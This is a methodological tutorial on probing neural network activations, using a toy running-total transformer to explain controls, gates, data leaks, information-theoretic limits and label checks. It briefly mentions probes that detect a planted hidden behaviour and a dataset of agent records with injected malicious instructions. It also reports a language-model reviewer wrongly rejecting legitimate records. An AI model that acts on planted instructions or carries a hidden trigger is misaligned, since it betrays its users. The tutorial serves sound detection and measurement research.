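# Gates and controls for probing neural networks during and after training

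## What a probe measures, and what gates and controls are for

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries partway through its computation. A network such as a language model processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every position in the input (roughly, every word or symbol), and the next layer turns these lists into new ones. An activation might have 128 numbers in a small research model and several thousand in a large one, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they carry, say, the tense of a verb. So researchers collect activations for many inputs where they already know the right answer (the ground truth), and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict that answer from the activation alone. The network's own weights, the numbers that its training adjusts, stay fixed while they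 train the probe.

A probe's high score on fresh inputs often does not prove that the network has worked something out. The problem gets worse when researchers repeat the measurement on checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved at particular steps during training, because a fault in the set-up can make the score climb from one checkpoint to the next and look like learning. Researchers guard against this with gates and controls. A gate is a check with a pass mark set in advance. If the check fails, researchers do not run the next stage or do not interpret its result. A control is a comparison run that keeps one alternative explanation and removes the effect of interest, so that anything left over must come from the alternative.

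### The probe and its score

Most probes are linear. Given an activation h, the probe computes

scores = Wh + b

where W holds one row of weights for each possible answer and b holds one offset for each. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b until the correct answers get high probabilities.

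Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named these classifiers probes, fitted them to successive layers of image-recognition networks, and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. More recent work uses probes to find where a model's reasoning goes wrong (*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, 2026), predict whether a model's medical answers are right (*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, 2026), and estimate how far a robot has progressed through its task (*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, 2026).

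The method is easier to check on a toy example. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives a sequence of whole numbers from 0 to 6. It uses a mechanism called attention to move information between positions. It is trained to output, after each number, the running total modulo 7 (the remainder after dividing the total by 7). For the sequence 3, 5, 6, 2, the correct outputs are 3, 1, 0, 2. The probe receives the activation at one position in a middle layer and must predict the running total modulo 7 at that position. With activations of 128 numbers and seven possible answers, the probe has 903 adjustable numbers.

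This is a realistic task. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained transformers on running totals modulo 17, over sequences of 16 integers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) gives an explicit construction for counting modulo any number, in which a single attention head adds up the inputs and a small feed-forward network (the part of a transformer that works on each position separately) looks up the remainder.

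To score the probe fairly, researchers divide the labelled examples into three splits. They train the probe on the training split, use the validation split to make choices such as which layer to use or when to stop training, and report the score on the test split. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, teaching material from an interpretability research group, recommends 80%, 10% and 10%. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs of correctness inside text-generating models, skips the validation step and reports the best score over all layers, choosing the layer by those same scores. The paper discloses this, but the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well the probe performs.

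A score also has to be compared with the chance rate, which is the score that guessing would get. In the toy case that is 1/7, or about 14%, provided the numbers from 0 to 6 come up equally often. If the researcher had used the digits 0 to 9 instead, the remainders 0, 1 and 2 would each turn up twice as often as the others at the first position, and a probe that always answered 0 would be right 20% of the time. The labels are worth counting because their frequencies determine the chance rate.

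Accuracy is even harder to interpret for yes-or-no questions when one answer is much more common than the other. A probe that predicts whether the running total is zero can score 86% by always outputting "no". In these cases researchers often use AUROC (also written AUC), the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0, whatever the mix of labels.

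When positives are rare, a probe can have a high AUROC even though most of its detections are false. *VERS* (2026) trained a probe to predict, at each paragraph break in a model's reasoning, whether a useful episode of self-doubt was about to start. The probe's AUROC was 0.84, but only about 0.5% of the breaks came before such an episode. The researchers acted on the top-scoring 10% of breaks, which included 36.6% of those that came before a useful episode. At that threshold, the probe flags 100 of every 1,000 breaks, and about two of those flags are correct.

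### How to score 95% without a running total

Suppose the toy probe predicts the running total correctly on 95% of its test examples. The network may have computed the total by that layer, but the probe could also reach 95% in at least four other ways.

The labels may be wrong. Suppose the script that writes them fails to carry the total forward and labels each position with the current number alone. The activation almost certainly still carries the current number, since the network has just read it, so the probe scores near 100% on a task that involves no adding. The mistake can't be detected from the score. In the toy case, a second, independently written script would catch it. With language data, the labels often come from an automatic grader, which somebody has to check. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language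 Models*, checked 200 graded answers by hand and agreed with the grader on 195. All five errors came from the grader for symbolic mathematics, which had marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting.

Examples may leak between the training and test splits. There are only 2,401 possible sequences of four numbers from 0 to 6. If the researcher draws 10,000 at random and trains on 8,000, about 96% of the test sequences will also be in the training split. A 903-parameter linear probe can't store much of that list, but a larger probe could memorize nearly all of it and pass the test without learning any general rule. The researcher can prevent this by dividing the distinct sequences between the splits before drawing examples. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* similarly keeps all of a model's attempts at one problem in the same split, and *VERS* splits its data by question.

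A probe may also rely on surface cues, which are features of the text that give the answer away without any computation by the network. In the toy case, the worst one is the answer itself. If the researcher feeds in finished sequences, with the correct totals already written after the inputs, and the probe reads the position where a total stands, it only has to recognise a symbol. Something similar happened with an early version of the code that Ghosh and colleagues used. It kept recording activations after the model had begun to answer, so output tokens got into data that was meant to come from the question alone. They fixed the bug and added an automatic test for it.

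In ordinary language the cues are more diffuse, and the usual check is a text baseline, a classifier that gets the words but no activations. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* reports an AUROC of about 0.81 for its probe on the smaller of two models, and 0.78 for a text baseline. The gap is small but statistically significant, so the activations add some information beyond the text, though the text baseline alone achieves nearly nine tenths of the probe's margin over chance.

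Finally, the probe may do the computation itself. In the construction from *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, the activation between the attention head and the feed-forward network holds the plain sum. A probe with a hidden layer can learn the table from sums to remainders and score 95% there, before the network has computed the remainder. This is one reason why Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, advise using the least powerful probe that works.

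A linear probe reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the probe still learns from labels. It can even do well on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, with its weights still random, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% through its layers. Researchers can estimate how much the probe contributes by training it on a control task, with arbitrary labels that it can only memorise.

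### What a gate decides and what a control decides

In the toy case, a sensible first gate would require the network to output the correct total on at least 99% of fresh sequences before anyone trains a probe on it. If the network fails, the researcher goes back to training it and doesn't train a probe yet.

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, ran an experiment much like the toy case. Three small transformers, rewarded only for the final answer, learned to answer modular-arithmetic questions whose solution involves an intermediate value between 0 and 15. All three got every test question right, which passed the first gate. Belay then trained linear probes for the intermediate value at 20 preselected places in one of the networks. The best probe reached 23.80% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing, so it had found something, but no place met the criteria Belay had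 set in advance. He therefore did not alter the activations or examine the other two networks. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of how models that take images handle spatial facts, also kept its thresholds when a gate failed and recorded the later experiments as not run.

The gate determines only whether to stop. It doesn't explain the low score, and Belay states that the intermediate value may be in the network in a form that linear probes can't read.

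A control, by contrast, can change how a probe's score should be interpreted without changing the score or the schedule. Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from five language models and trained probes to predict, before the model began answering, whether the ten would disagree. On factual recall questions, the probes became useful on average about 7% of the way through the layers, compared with 28% for mathematical reasoning. But in 9 of the 11 recall settings, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that early layer. The probes' early success may therefore reflect only the wording of the questions, and it doesn't show that the network settles early whether it can recall a fact.

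That study had already used the same comparison as part of a gate. A setting qualified for analysis only if a probe at some depth reached an AUROC of 0.65 and beat the text baseline. All 24 settings in the final analysis passed. A problem appeared only when the researchers applied the baseline to the exact layer their claim was about.

Each control rules out one alternative explanation for a probe's score, but not the others. In the medical study on probe robustness, the researchers shuffled the correct/incorrect labels and retrained the probe, and the average AUROC dropped to 0.488, from between 0.71 and 0.77 with the real labels. This rules out a probe that scores well by fitting noise. It does not support the researchers' broader conclusion that the probe reads a correctness signal and not some spurious structure. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including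 the wording of the questions, so the score of a probe that relied entirely on wording would also have dropped.

Gates can be faulty too, usually because somebody set the pass mark without trying the measurement first. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of language models as graders, describes two gates that no grader of the kind under test could have passed. A small pilot that cost three yuan exposed one of them, but only after the project had logged 52,988 attempts.

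### Three claims that people run together

"The network has learned the running total" can mean three things. It can mean that the total is decodable, so that a stated kind of probe recovers it from the activations better than a stated baseline does. It can mean that the network can do the task, as judged by its outputs. Or it can mean that the network uses the total, so that changing this information inside the network would change the output as arithmetic predicts.

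A probe's accuracy can differ from the network's own accuracy. For example, at an early checkpoint of the toy network, the attention head might already add up the inputs while the later layers are still useless. A strong enough probe would recover the total, while the network's own outputs stayed at 14% accuracy.

Belay's transformers show the reverse. They answered perfectly, but linear probes mostly failed to recover an intermediate value. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model. The researchers probed the activations for information about an option the model had not chosen. The probe stayed near chance and far below a baseline built from the text and the observed choice. The model had already passed a competence test, so the researchers could set aside the explanation that it couldn't do the task. The remaining explanations were that the activations did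 not make the information accessible under those conditions or that the probe was the wrong tool for reading it.

A probe can also decode information that the network does not use. The Bau Lab tutorial gives the plausible hypothetical example of a probe that recovers the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, from a model that has no evident reason to count vowels. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found real cases in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count, so a low probe score does not prove that a network ignores the information.

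Which of the three claims must hold depends on the probe's purpose. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a model was about to switch to a hidden behaviour planted in it. For such an alarm to work, the first claim must hold on new inputs, but nobody needs to know whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. An explanation of how a network adds numbers requires all three claims.

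Control experiments and comparisons with untrained networks test whether a probe's success reflects information the network has learned to represent. Scoring the network's outputs on the same examples tests whether it can do the task, and interventions, which are deliberate changes to the activations, test whether it uses what the probe found. If all of these measurements are repeated across a series of checkpoints, the order in which they rise is also evidence, provided the labels, splits and probe stay the same.

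## Theory: what probe accuracy can and cannot establish

A large enough probe can add up the toy network's inputs itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the same problem arises whenever the activations keep everything that was in the input. A strong enough probe can then recover any property that can be computed from the input, whether or not the network has computed it. A high score without a baseline is therefore little evidence that the network has computed the property.

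### Why a strong enough probe always succeeds

The argument uses three quantities from information theory. The entropy H(Z) is the average number of bits it takes to tell somebody the value of Z. For a running total with seven equally likely values, that is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. The conditional entropy H(Z | R) is the number of bits it still takes if the listener can already see the activation R. The mutual information is the difference between them:

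I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

If R determines the total, the mutual information is 2.81 bits. If R has nothing to do with the total, it is zero.

Let X be the input sequence. The network computes R from X, and a computation can't add information about Z that X lacked, so I(Z; R) ≤ I(Z; X) by the data-processing inequality. If no two inputs produce the same activation, X can be recovered from R with unlimited computing power. The same inequality then gives I(Z; X) ≤ I(Z; R), so the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the activations of BERT, an early transformer language model, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does.

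In the toy case, suppose a network with random weights gives each of the 2,401 possible sequences a different activation. A probe that stores all 2,401 activations with their correct totals will score 100%, even though the network has never learned to add. Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that an expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless representation.

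Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs give different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved this for standard transformer language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). With probability one, two different prompts give different final activations at the last position, both when the weights are random and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. The guarantee can fail if the network rounds numbers to low precision or uses non-smooth functions.

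Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the activations at one layer. It goes through the positions in order and tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the activation. Together with a script that adds modulo 7, it would recover the toy network's running total perfectly at every checkpoint, including the first. Few people would call it a probe, because it needs the network's weights, but it shows that the amount of information in the activations doesn't grow during training. Training can, however, change how easily a limited probe extracts that information.

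A real probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the right answer. This is never smaller than H(Z | R), apart from sampling error, so

I(Z; R) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy

A toy probe with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits shows that the activation carries at least 2.31 bits about the total. A better probe raises this lower bound, so a low bound from a bad probe doesn't show that the information is missing.

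Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with a baseline, fastText, which gives each word one list of numbers regardless of its sentence. In English, a word's part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on fastText reduced this uncertainty to 0.39 bits, and a probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23. The surrounding sentence therefore removed only another 0.16 bits, about 4% of the original 3.61. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages they tested.

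In most of the other languages, BERT did worse than fastText. In theory, this can't happen with perfect probes, because each word's identity can be recovered from its BERT activation. The researchers attributed the result to finite training data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information in a way that accounts for this limit. For a learner with finite data, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so a network's processing can increase the information the learner can extract.

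### Counting the bits a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that reflects both how well a probe predicts labels and how much effort it takes to achieve that. In their setup, a sender has the activations and their labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. That is 1 bit when p is 1/2, 3 bits when p is 1/8, and almost 0 when p is close to 1.

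The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the cost of supplying one has to count too. In the method called online coding, the sender transmits the first block of labels without any probe. Both sides then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂ and so on, the total is

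L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose we have 800 running totals from two layers of the toy network, and a probe trained on all 800 labels scores 95% on fresh sequences at either layer. In layer A, each total has its own well-separated region of activation space. In layer B, the regions are tangled, and the probe needs many more examples to tell them apart.

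| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Layer A | Layer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | none | 281 bits | 281 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 bits | 270 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 | 60 bits | 400 bits |
| 401–800 | 400 | 40 bits | 320 bits |
| Total | | 481 bits | 1,271 bits |

Sending all 800 labels without a probe would take 2,246 bits. A probe on layer A compresses them by a factor of 4.7 and a probe on layer B by a factor of 1.8, although both reach the same final accuracy.

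Voita and Titov used a second method, variational coding, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. A weight takes fewer bits if it can be sent imprecisely without hurting the predictions. The two methods broadly agreed. On the word-level input layer of ELMo, an older language model, their probe was more accurate on a control task with arbitrary labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the arbitrary labels took 267 kilobits to send, and the real ones took 163. Across ten probe sizes, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary labels in eight cases, but the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

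Description length still needs a baseline. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the input layer with random ones, the activations still compressed part-of-speech labels by a factor of 41, compared with 54 for the first layer of the trained model. On one task, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained model's second layer than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), while the online code was shorter for the trained layer.

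### When the probe is right and the network is wrong

Suppose the toy network outputs 4 when the correct total is 2, and a probe on its final activation outputs 2. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) explains why this doesn't show that the network had the answer and lost it in the output step, which turns the final activation into seven scores, one for each possible answer.

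Let Z be the correct answer, R the final activation, S the list of scores, and Ẑ the answer with the highest score. Somebody who has R can compute S, so telling them S adds nothing, and H(Z | R) = H(Z | R, S). Taking R away can't make them more certain on average, so H(Z | R, S) ≤ H(Z | S). The network computes Ẑ from S, so the same two steps give H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ). Put together:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

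The gap between the first two terms is the information lost in converting the activation to scores, and the gap between the last two is the information lost by keeping only the highest-scoring answer. Comparing a probe on R with the network's chosen answer combines both losses.

The second gap can account for everything. For example, let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the final activation be Z, and let the two scores be 0 and Z − 2.

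| Correct answer Z | Scores S | Chosen answer Ẑ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0, −2) | 0 |
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0 |

The network always answers 0, so it is wrong half the time, and a probe on R gives the correct answer every time the network is wrong. Yet the scores determine Z exactly, because the second score is −2 for one value of Z and −1 for the other. In bits, H(Z | R) = 0, H(Z | S) = 0 and H(Z | Ẑ) = 1. The output step therefore loses no information about Z, and adding 1.5 to the second score would make every answer correct.

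Accuracy on errors can mean little when there are only two possible answers. In this example, the correct answer is 1 on every error, so a probe that ignored the activation and always output 1 would also be right on all of them.

A fairer test is to train one decoder on R and another on S, using the same examples, and compare their cross-entropies on fresh data. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, and detected no advantage for the final activation on a late checkpoint's errors. Each cross-entropy is only an upper bound on the corresponding conditional entropy, so the difference between the two can be larger or smaller than the true difference. Even the exact conditional entropies may not be very useful. The toy network's seven scores, at full precision, probably differ for all 2,401 sequences, so an unlimited decoder could recover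 the total from them regardless of what the output step did. It is therefore more useful to compare decoders with the same limits.

### How large should a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe's own ability to learn as well as on the activations it is given. In their experiments on ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3%. The larger probe was also far better at memorising the arbitrary labels of a control task, so they suggest that its extra 0.1 percentage points may come from the probe itself. The larger probe also tended to label "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct label was singular proper noun. They hypothesise that it picked up separate signs of plurality and of being a name, and combined them into a distinction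 that the activations didn't encode.

The best reason to prefer a simple probe is that it tests whether the information is in a form that later layers could readily use. Pimentel and colleagues grant this point, though they argue for large probes. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) adds some practical support, citing studies that changed a model's behaviour by adding directions found by linear probes to its activations.

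The case for using the largest probe is strongest when a small one fails, because the information may still be present in a form the small probe can't extract, as in Belay's experiment. Hewitt and Liang tested whether probes could identify which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. Their simplest probe reached 89.0% and the larger ones 92.3% and 93.9%, and they accepted that the simple probe couldn't extract some of the syntax. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar result in several languages, where a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones.

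Pimentel and colleagues go further and deny any difference between a probe learning a task and a probe finding the information in the activations. In their view, researchers should use the best probe they can train and compare its score with a baseline. They also object to choosing probes for being bad at memorising, because memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. On the mislabelled plurals, they reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so relying on the smaller one would mislead researchers more often.

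The choice between linear and non-linear probes sometimes makes no difference to the conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that non-linear probes scored higher than linear ones but led to the same conclusions, including the layers at which accuracy rose and fell. When the choice does matter, researchers can report results for a range of probe sizes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends plotting accuracy against complexity and keeping only the probes that no other probe beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Researchers can then compare two networks by their whole curves.

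The case for a limited probe seems stronger for measurements during training. An unlimited probe would score the same at every checkpoint, so only a limited one can reveal a change. Researchers should therefore fix the probe's type, size and number of training labels before comparing checkpoints, and report all three. To claim that a network lacks some information, they should also try larger probes.

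### Naming the quantity

Part of this dispute comes from the word "encodes", which some researchers use to mean "a probe can recover it" and others to mean "the network uses it". In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should state the estimand for every interpretability claim, meaning the exact quantity that would answer the question. They sort these quantities into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association is about whether two things go together, intervention is about what happens on average if somebody changes one of them, and counterfactuals are about what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different.

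A probe's score belongs to the first level. In the toy case, the claim would be that some linear probe recovers the running total from layer 2 with at least 95% accuracy on fresh sequences. Many probes could do this while using different directions in the activation. A claim that the model uses the total would have to specify an intervention, such as replacing one component of the activation with its value from another sequence, and the expected change in output. Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state which explanations their evidence can't distinguish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a basic issue of statistical inference, namely whether the available data can determine a single answer.

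Joshi and colleagues had a language model classify claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often wording goes beyond evidence. Of 185 claims, 53.5% used language that could be read as stronger than the method supported. In 12.4% the gap was two levels, typically a probing result reported with a verb like "encodes". These figures are rough because seven language models that repeated the classification agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps, and a more lenient treatment of conventional phrases lowers the first figure to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the underlying findings are wrong.

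Measuring the quantity can take a lot of work, because evidence from interventions requires many experiments and somebody often has to judge the outputs. A script can check each total from the toy network, but judging whether a chatbot has refused a request is harder. Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual guarantees as exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice.

Neel Nanda and others would instead judge interpretability work by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over only if the evidence rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere, and they cite probes that stopped working when the data changed. For a probe that serves only as an alarm, though, testing on varied new data may find such failures with less work. Joshi and colleagues accept that this kind of testing partly addresses the problem,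 and they have yet to show that their framework can predict failures. Even without that evidence, a researcher who can't run any interventions can follow their advice on wording and write "a linear probe recovers the total" instead of "the network encodes the total".

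## Tasks and models with known answers: why correctness checks come before training

The statement "a linear probe recovers the total" is true only if the labels are totals. If they aren't, the network may learn the wrong rule perfectly, and later measurements that rely on the same labels won't reveal the error. A researcher who finds the mistake after training has to retrain the network and, in a study of checkpoints, save and probe the whole series again. Most checks on a label script take minutes, so it makes sense to run them before training.

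### A network that learns the wrong total

Suppose the researcher wrote the label script for sequences that begin with a start marker, at which the running total is 0. The final version of the network gets no start marker, but the script still puts the 0 first and cuts the list of labels to the length of the input, so every label is one position too late.

| Input | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
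| Correct total | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Label in the file | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The network can learn this rule easily, because it only has to leave the current number out of the sum. Training loss falls close to zero, and the network passes the 99% competence gate because the same script wrote the gate's answers. A linear probe trained on these labels then recovers the earlier total from the middle layer, and all the results look consistent. But the label matches the true total only when the current number is 0, so a network that follows the labels perfectly gets the running total right one time in seven, which is the chance rate.

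Correcting only the probe's labels doesn't fix the experiment. The activations probably contain both the earlier total and the current number, so a probe with a hidden layer might add them and score well, while a linear probe might fail. Neither result would be much evidence about how networks learn running totals, because nobody trained this network to compute them. If only the probe's labels had been wrong, the researcher could have refitted the probe on the saved activations.

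A shift in the other direction is easier to notice because each label would be the total after the next number, which the network hasn't seen yet, so its accuracy would stay at 14%. Faults go unnoticed when the labels still follow a rule the network can learn.

### Checking the label script

Somebody who hasn't seen the first script should write a second one from the task description, preferably using a different method. If the first script carries a remainder forward, the second can add up the sequence again at each position and divide once. Two people rarely make the same coding error, but they can misread a description in the same way. For example, "the total at each position" doesn't make clear whether the current number is included, so the description should contain a worked example.

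For short inputs, the researcher can compare the two scripts on every possible sequence. There are only 2,800 sequences of one to four numbers, and a laptop can check them all in under a second. With the shifted labels, the scripts would disagree at six positions out of seven. Longer inputs also need testing because some bugs appear only there, but there are about 33 trillion sequences of 16 numbers, so the researcher has to use random samples. For example, a script that keeps the plain sum in a single byte can't store anything above 255, so it is right on every sequence of up to 42 numbers but can go wrong on longer ones.

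A person should also work out by hand a few cases where mistakes are likely. In the toy task these might be a single number, a sum of exactly 7 (3, 4 gives 3, 0) and the largest possible inputs (6, 6, 6, 6 gives 6, 5, 4, 3). A row of zeros is a poor choice because its correct and shifted labels are identical.

It is worth checking that the tests can fail. *TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write formal specifications of computer systems, which a program called a model checker verifies. A specification can pass by making a claim that is always true and therefore uninformative. To catch this, the researchers made a small change to the claim in each passing specification, such as turning "equals" into "does not equal", and reran the checker. If the altered claim also passed, the original got no credit. For one version of the model, this disqualified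 one of the seven specifications that had passed. The same method works for label checks. If a researcher deliberately shifts the labels by one position and every test still passes, the tests can't detect that fault.

### Checking the dataset

A dataset with correct labels can still be flawed, for example when related examples end up on both sides of a split. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* used several attempts by a model at each mathematics problem. When the researchers split the data by attempt instead of by problem, 97.6% of the validation attempts shared a problem with a training attempt. The probe's AUROC for detecting wrong answers on the smaller model hardly changed (0.817, against 0.814 when they split by problem), but the leak would have changed another finding. The gap between the probe's miss rates for two kinds of wrong answer rose from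 0.037 to 0.085, above the minimum of 0.08 that the researchers had set in advance.

Label balance needs checking by position as well as overall. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a dataset of 12,536 synthetic records of AI agents using software tools. Of these, 7,036 contain a planted malicious instruction, and the labels mark the step where it enters. The instruction enters at step 2 in 4,053 of them, so a detector that always predicted "step 2" would be right 58% of the time on the records with an instruction. The paper lists the early position as a limitation.

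Researchers should also try to solve the task with a trivial rule. In the toy case, copying the current number gives the correct total every time at the first position and one time in seven after that. On sequences of four numbers, the rule averages 36% accuracy, more than twice the chance rate, without any adding. Researchers can catch this by reporting accuracy separately for each position.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain found a much stronger shortcut in their own data: a probe trained on it could score very well by recognising names. Each record is set in a fictional world with named people and a company. Because of how the generating jobs started in parallel, most worlds in four of the five subject areas appeared with only one type of record. A lookup rule that ignored the agent's behaviour and returned each world's most common category in the training data separated successful attacks from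 everything else with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always giving the more common answer. In the email area, where all types of record shared the same worlds, the lookup scored only 47.7%.

Trivial rules can also be hard to beat. In the study of reasoning failures, a probe trained to find the step at which an attempt became unrecoverable came within two steps of the labelled step 46.3% of the time on average. A rule with one adjustable number, based only on the length of the attempt, did so 46.9% of the time.

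Finally, each label has to be paired with the right activation. Networks usually process sequences in batches, and the software pads shorter sequences with blank tokens. If a batch contains the sequences [3, 5, 6, 2] and [1, 4], and the blanks go on the left, the second sequence becomes [blank, blank, 1, 4]. A researcher who expects the 4 at position 2 will read the activation of a blank.

In the study of reasoning failures, the code added padding on the left but didn't shift the stored positions, so the probes read activations up to 512 tokens too early. When the probes were meant to read the last step of an attempt, the position they read fell inside that step only about half the time. The researchers disclosed this and limited their conclusion about locating failures to the activations as stored, but they did not repeat the measurements with corrected positions.

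Printing each token next to its label would catch many such errors. Another test is to train a probe to predict the current number from the network's first activations, before attention has moved any information between positions. It should score close to 100% on the current number and near chance on its neighbours.

### How many labels to check by hand

If a fraction e of the test labels is wrong, a probe that always gives the true answer will score 1 − e. With 5% wrong labels, a perfect probe scores 95%. A higher score would be a bad sign, since the probe can reach it only by reproducing some of the errors.

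To estimate e, somebody has to check a random sample. Suppose they check 300 labels and find no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a shortcut, the upper bound after n labels without an error is roughly 3/n, so 100 clean labels give a bound of 3% and it takes 3,000 to get down to 0.1%.

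The bound applies to the dataset as a whole. If only 30 of the 300 labels belong to a particular kind of example, the bound for that kind is about 10%. Pinjari and Saint-Germain dealt with this by drawing 200 records from each of six types. They read all 1,200 in full and judged every label correct in 99.6% of them. That leaves roughly five bad records, which puts the upper bound just under 1%.

They also had a language model review the data, but it wrongly rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 records in which an agent correctly followed a legitimate request that looked suspicious. It also often reported that labels were in the wrong order, although a program had confirmed that the order was valid in every record. A language model may still be useful for finding records that a person should check, but it doesn't replace the person's review.

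Hand-checking is harder when the labels are estimates. In the study of reasoning failures, the researchers decided where an attempt had failed by restarting the model from several points along it and counting how often it reached the correct answer. They did this in two collections with different numbers of restarts. Of 815 attempts labeled in one collection as failing partway through, 84 had a different label in the other, so the labels in at least one collection must be wrong for 5% or more of these attempts. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the highest score any probe could reach against such labels.

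Test sets also need to be large enough. Spencer and colleagues first evaluated their model on six problems. With so few, the score of a model that solves half of all problems has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, so they couldn't tell an improvement from luck. They moved to 30 problems, where each problem still changes the score by 3.3 points.

### Random errors and systematic errors

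The damage from wrong labels depends on their pattern as well as their rate. Suppose 10% of the toy network's training labels are random wrong numbers. The correct total is still the most common label for each sequence, so a network that doesn't memorise the exceptions can learn to add. But its average loss can't fall below 0.73 bits per label, which gives a researcher who expects a loss near zero a reason to investigate. The shifted labels follow an exact rule, so the loss can fall to zero.

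Systematic errors can also tie the labels to an irrelevant feature of the input. In the study of reasoning failures, the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their form, such as "true" when the answer key had "yes". The researchers trained their probes on these labels and separately reported the results with corrected labels. Most of the main results changed little. The largest change was in the rate at which a probe missed one kind of failure, which fell from 79.7% to 77.9%.

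One comparison was much more sensitive to label errors. The researchers had decided in advance that a classifier using the model's internal features had to beat the best baseline without such access by 0.05 AUROC. On the smaller model, the margin was 0.049, just short of the threshold. After they removed every problem whose label might be faulty, the margin rose to 0.065, because the baseline's AUROC fell further (from 0.618 to 0.578) than the classifier's (from 0.667 to 0.643).

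A plausible explanation is that the grading errors occurred on questions with a recognisable form, so a baseline that read the question could predict the errors. But the difficulty of the removed problems may also have been easy to judge from the text, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations. In either case, cleaning the labels after seeing the results supports a weaker claim than cleaning them beforehand, because the results can influence what the researchers remove.

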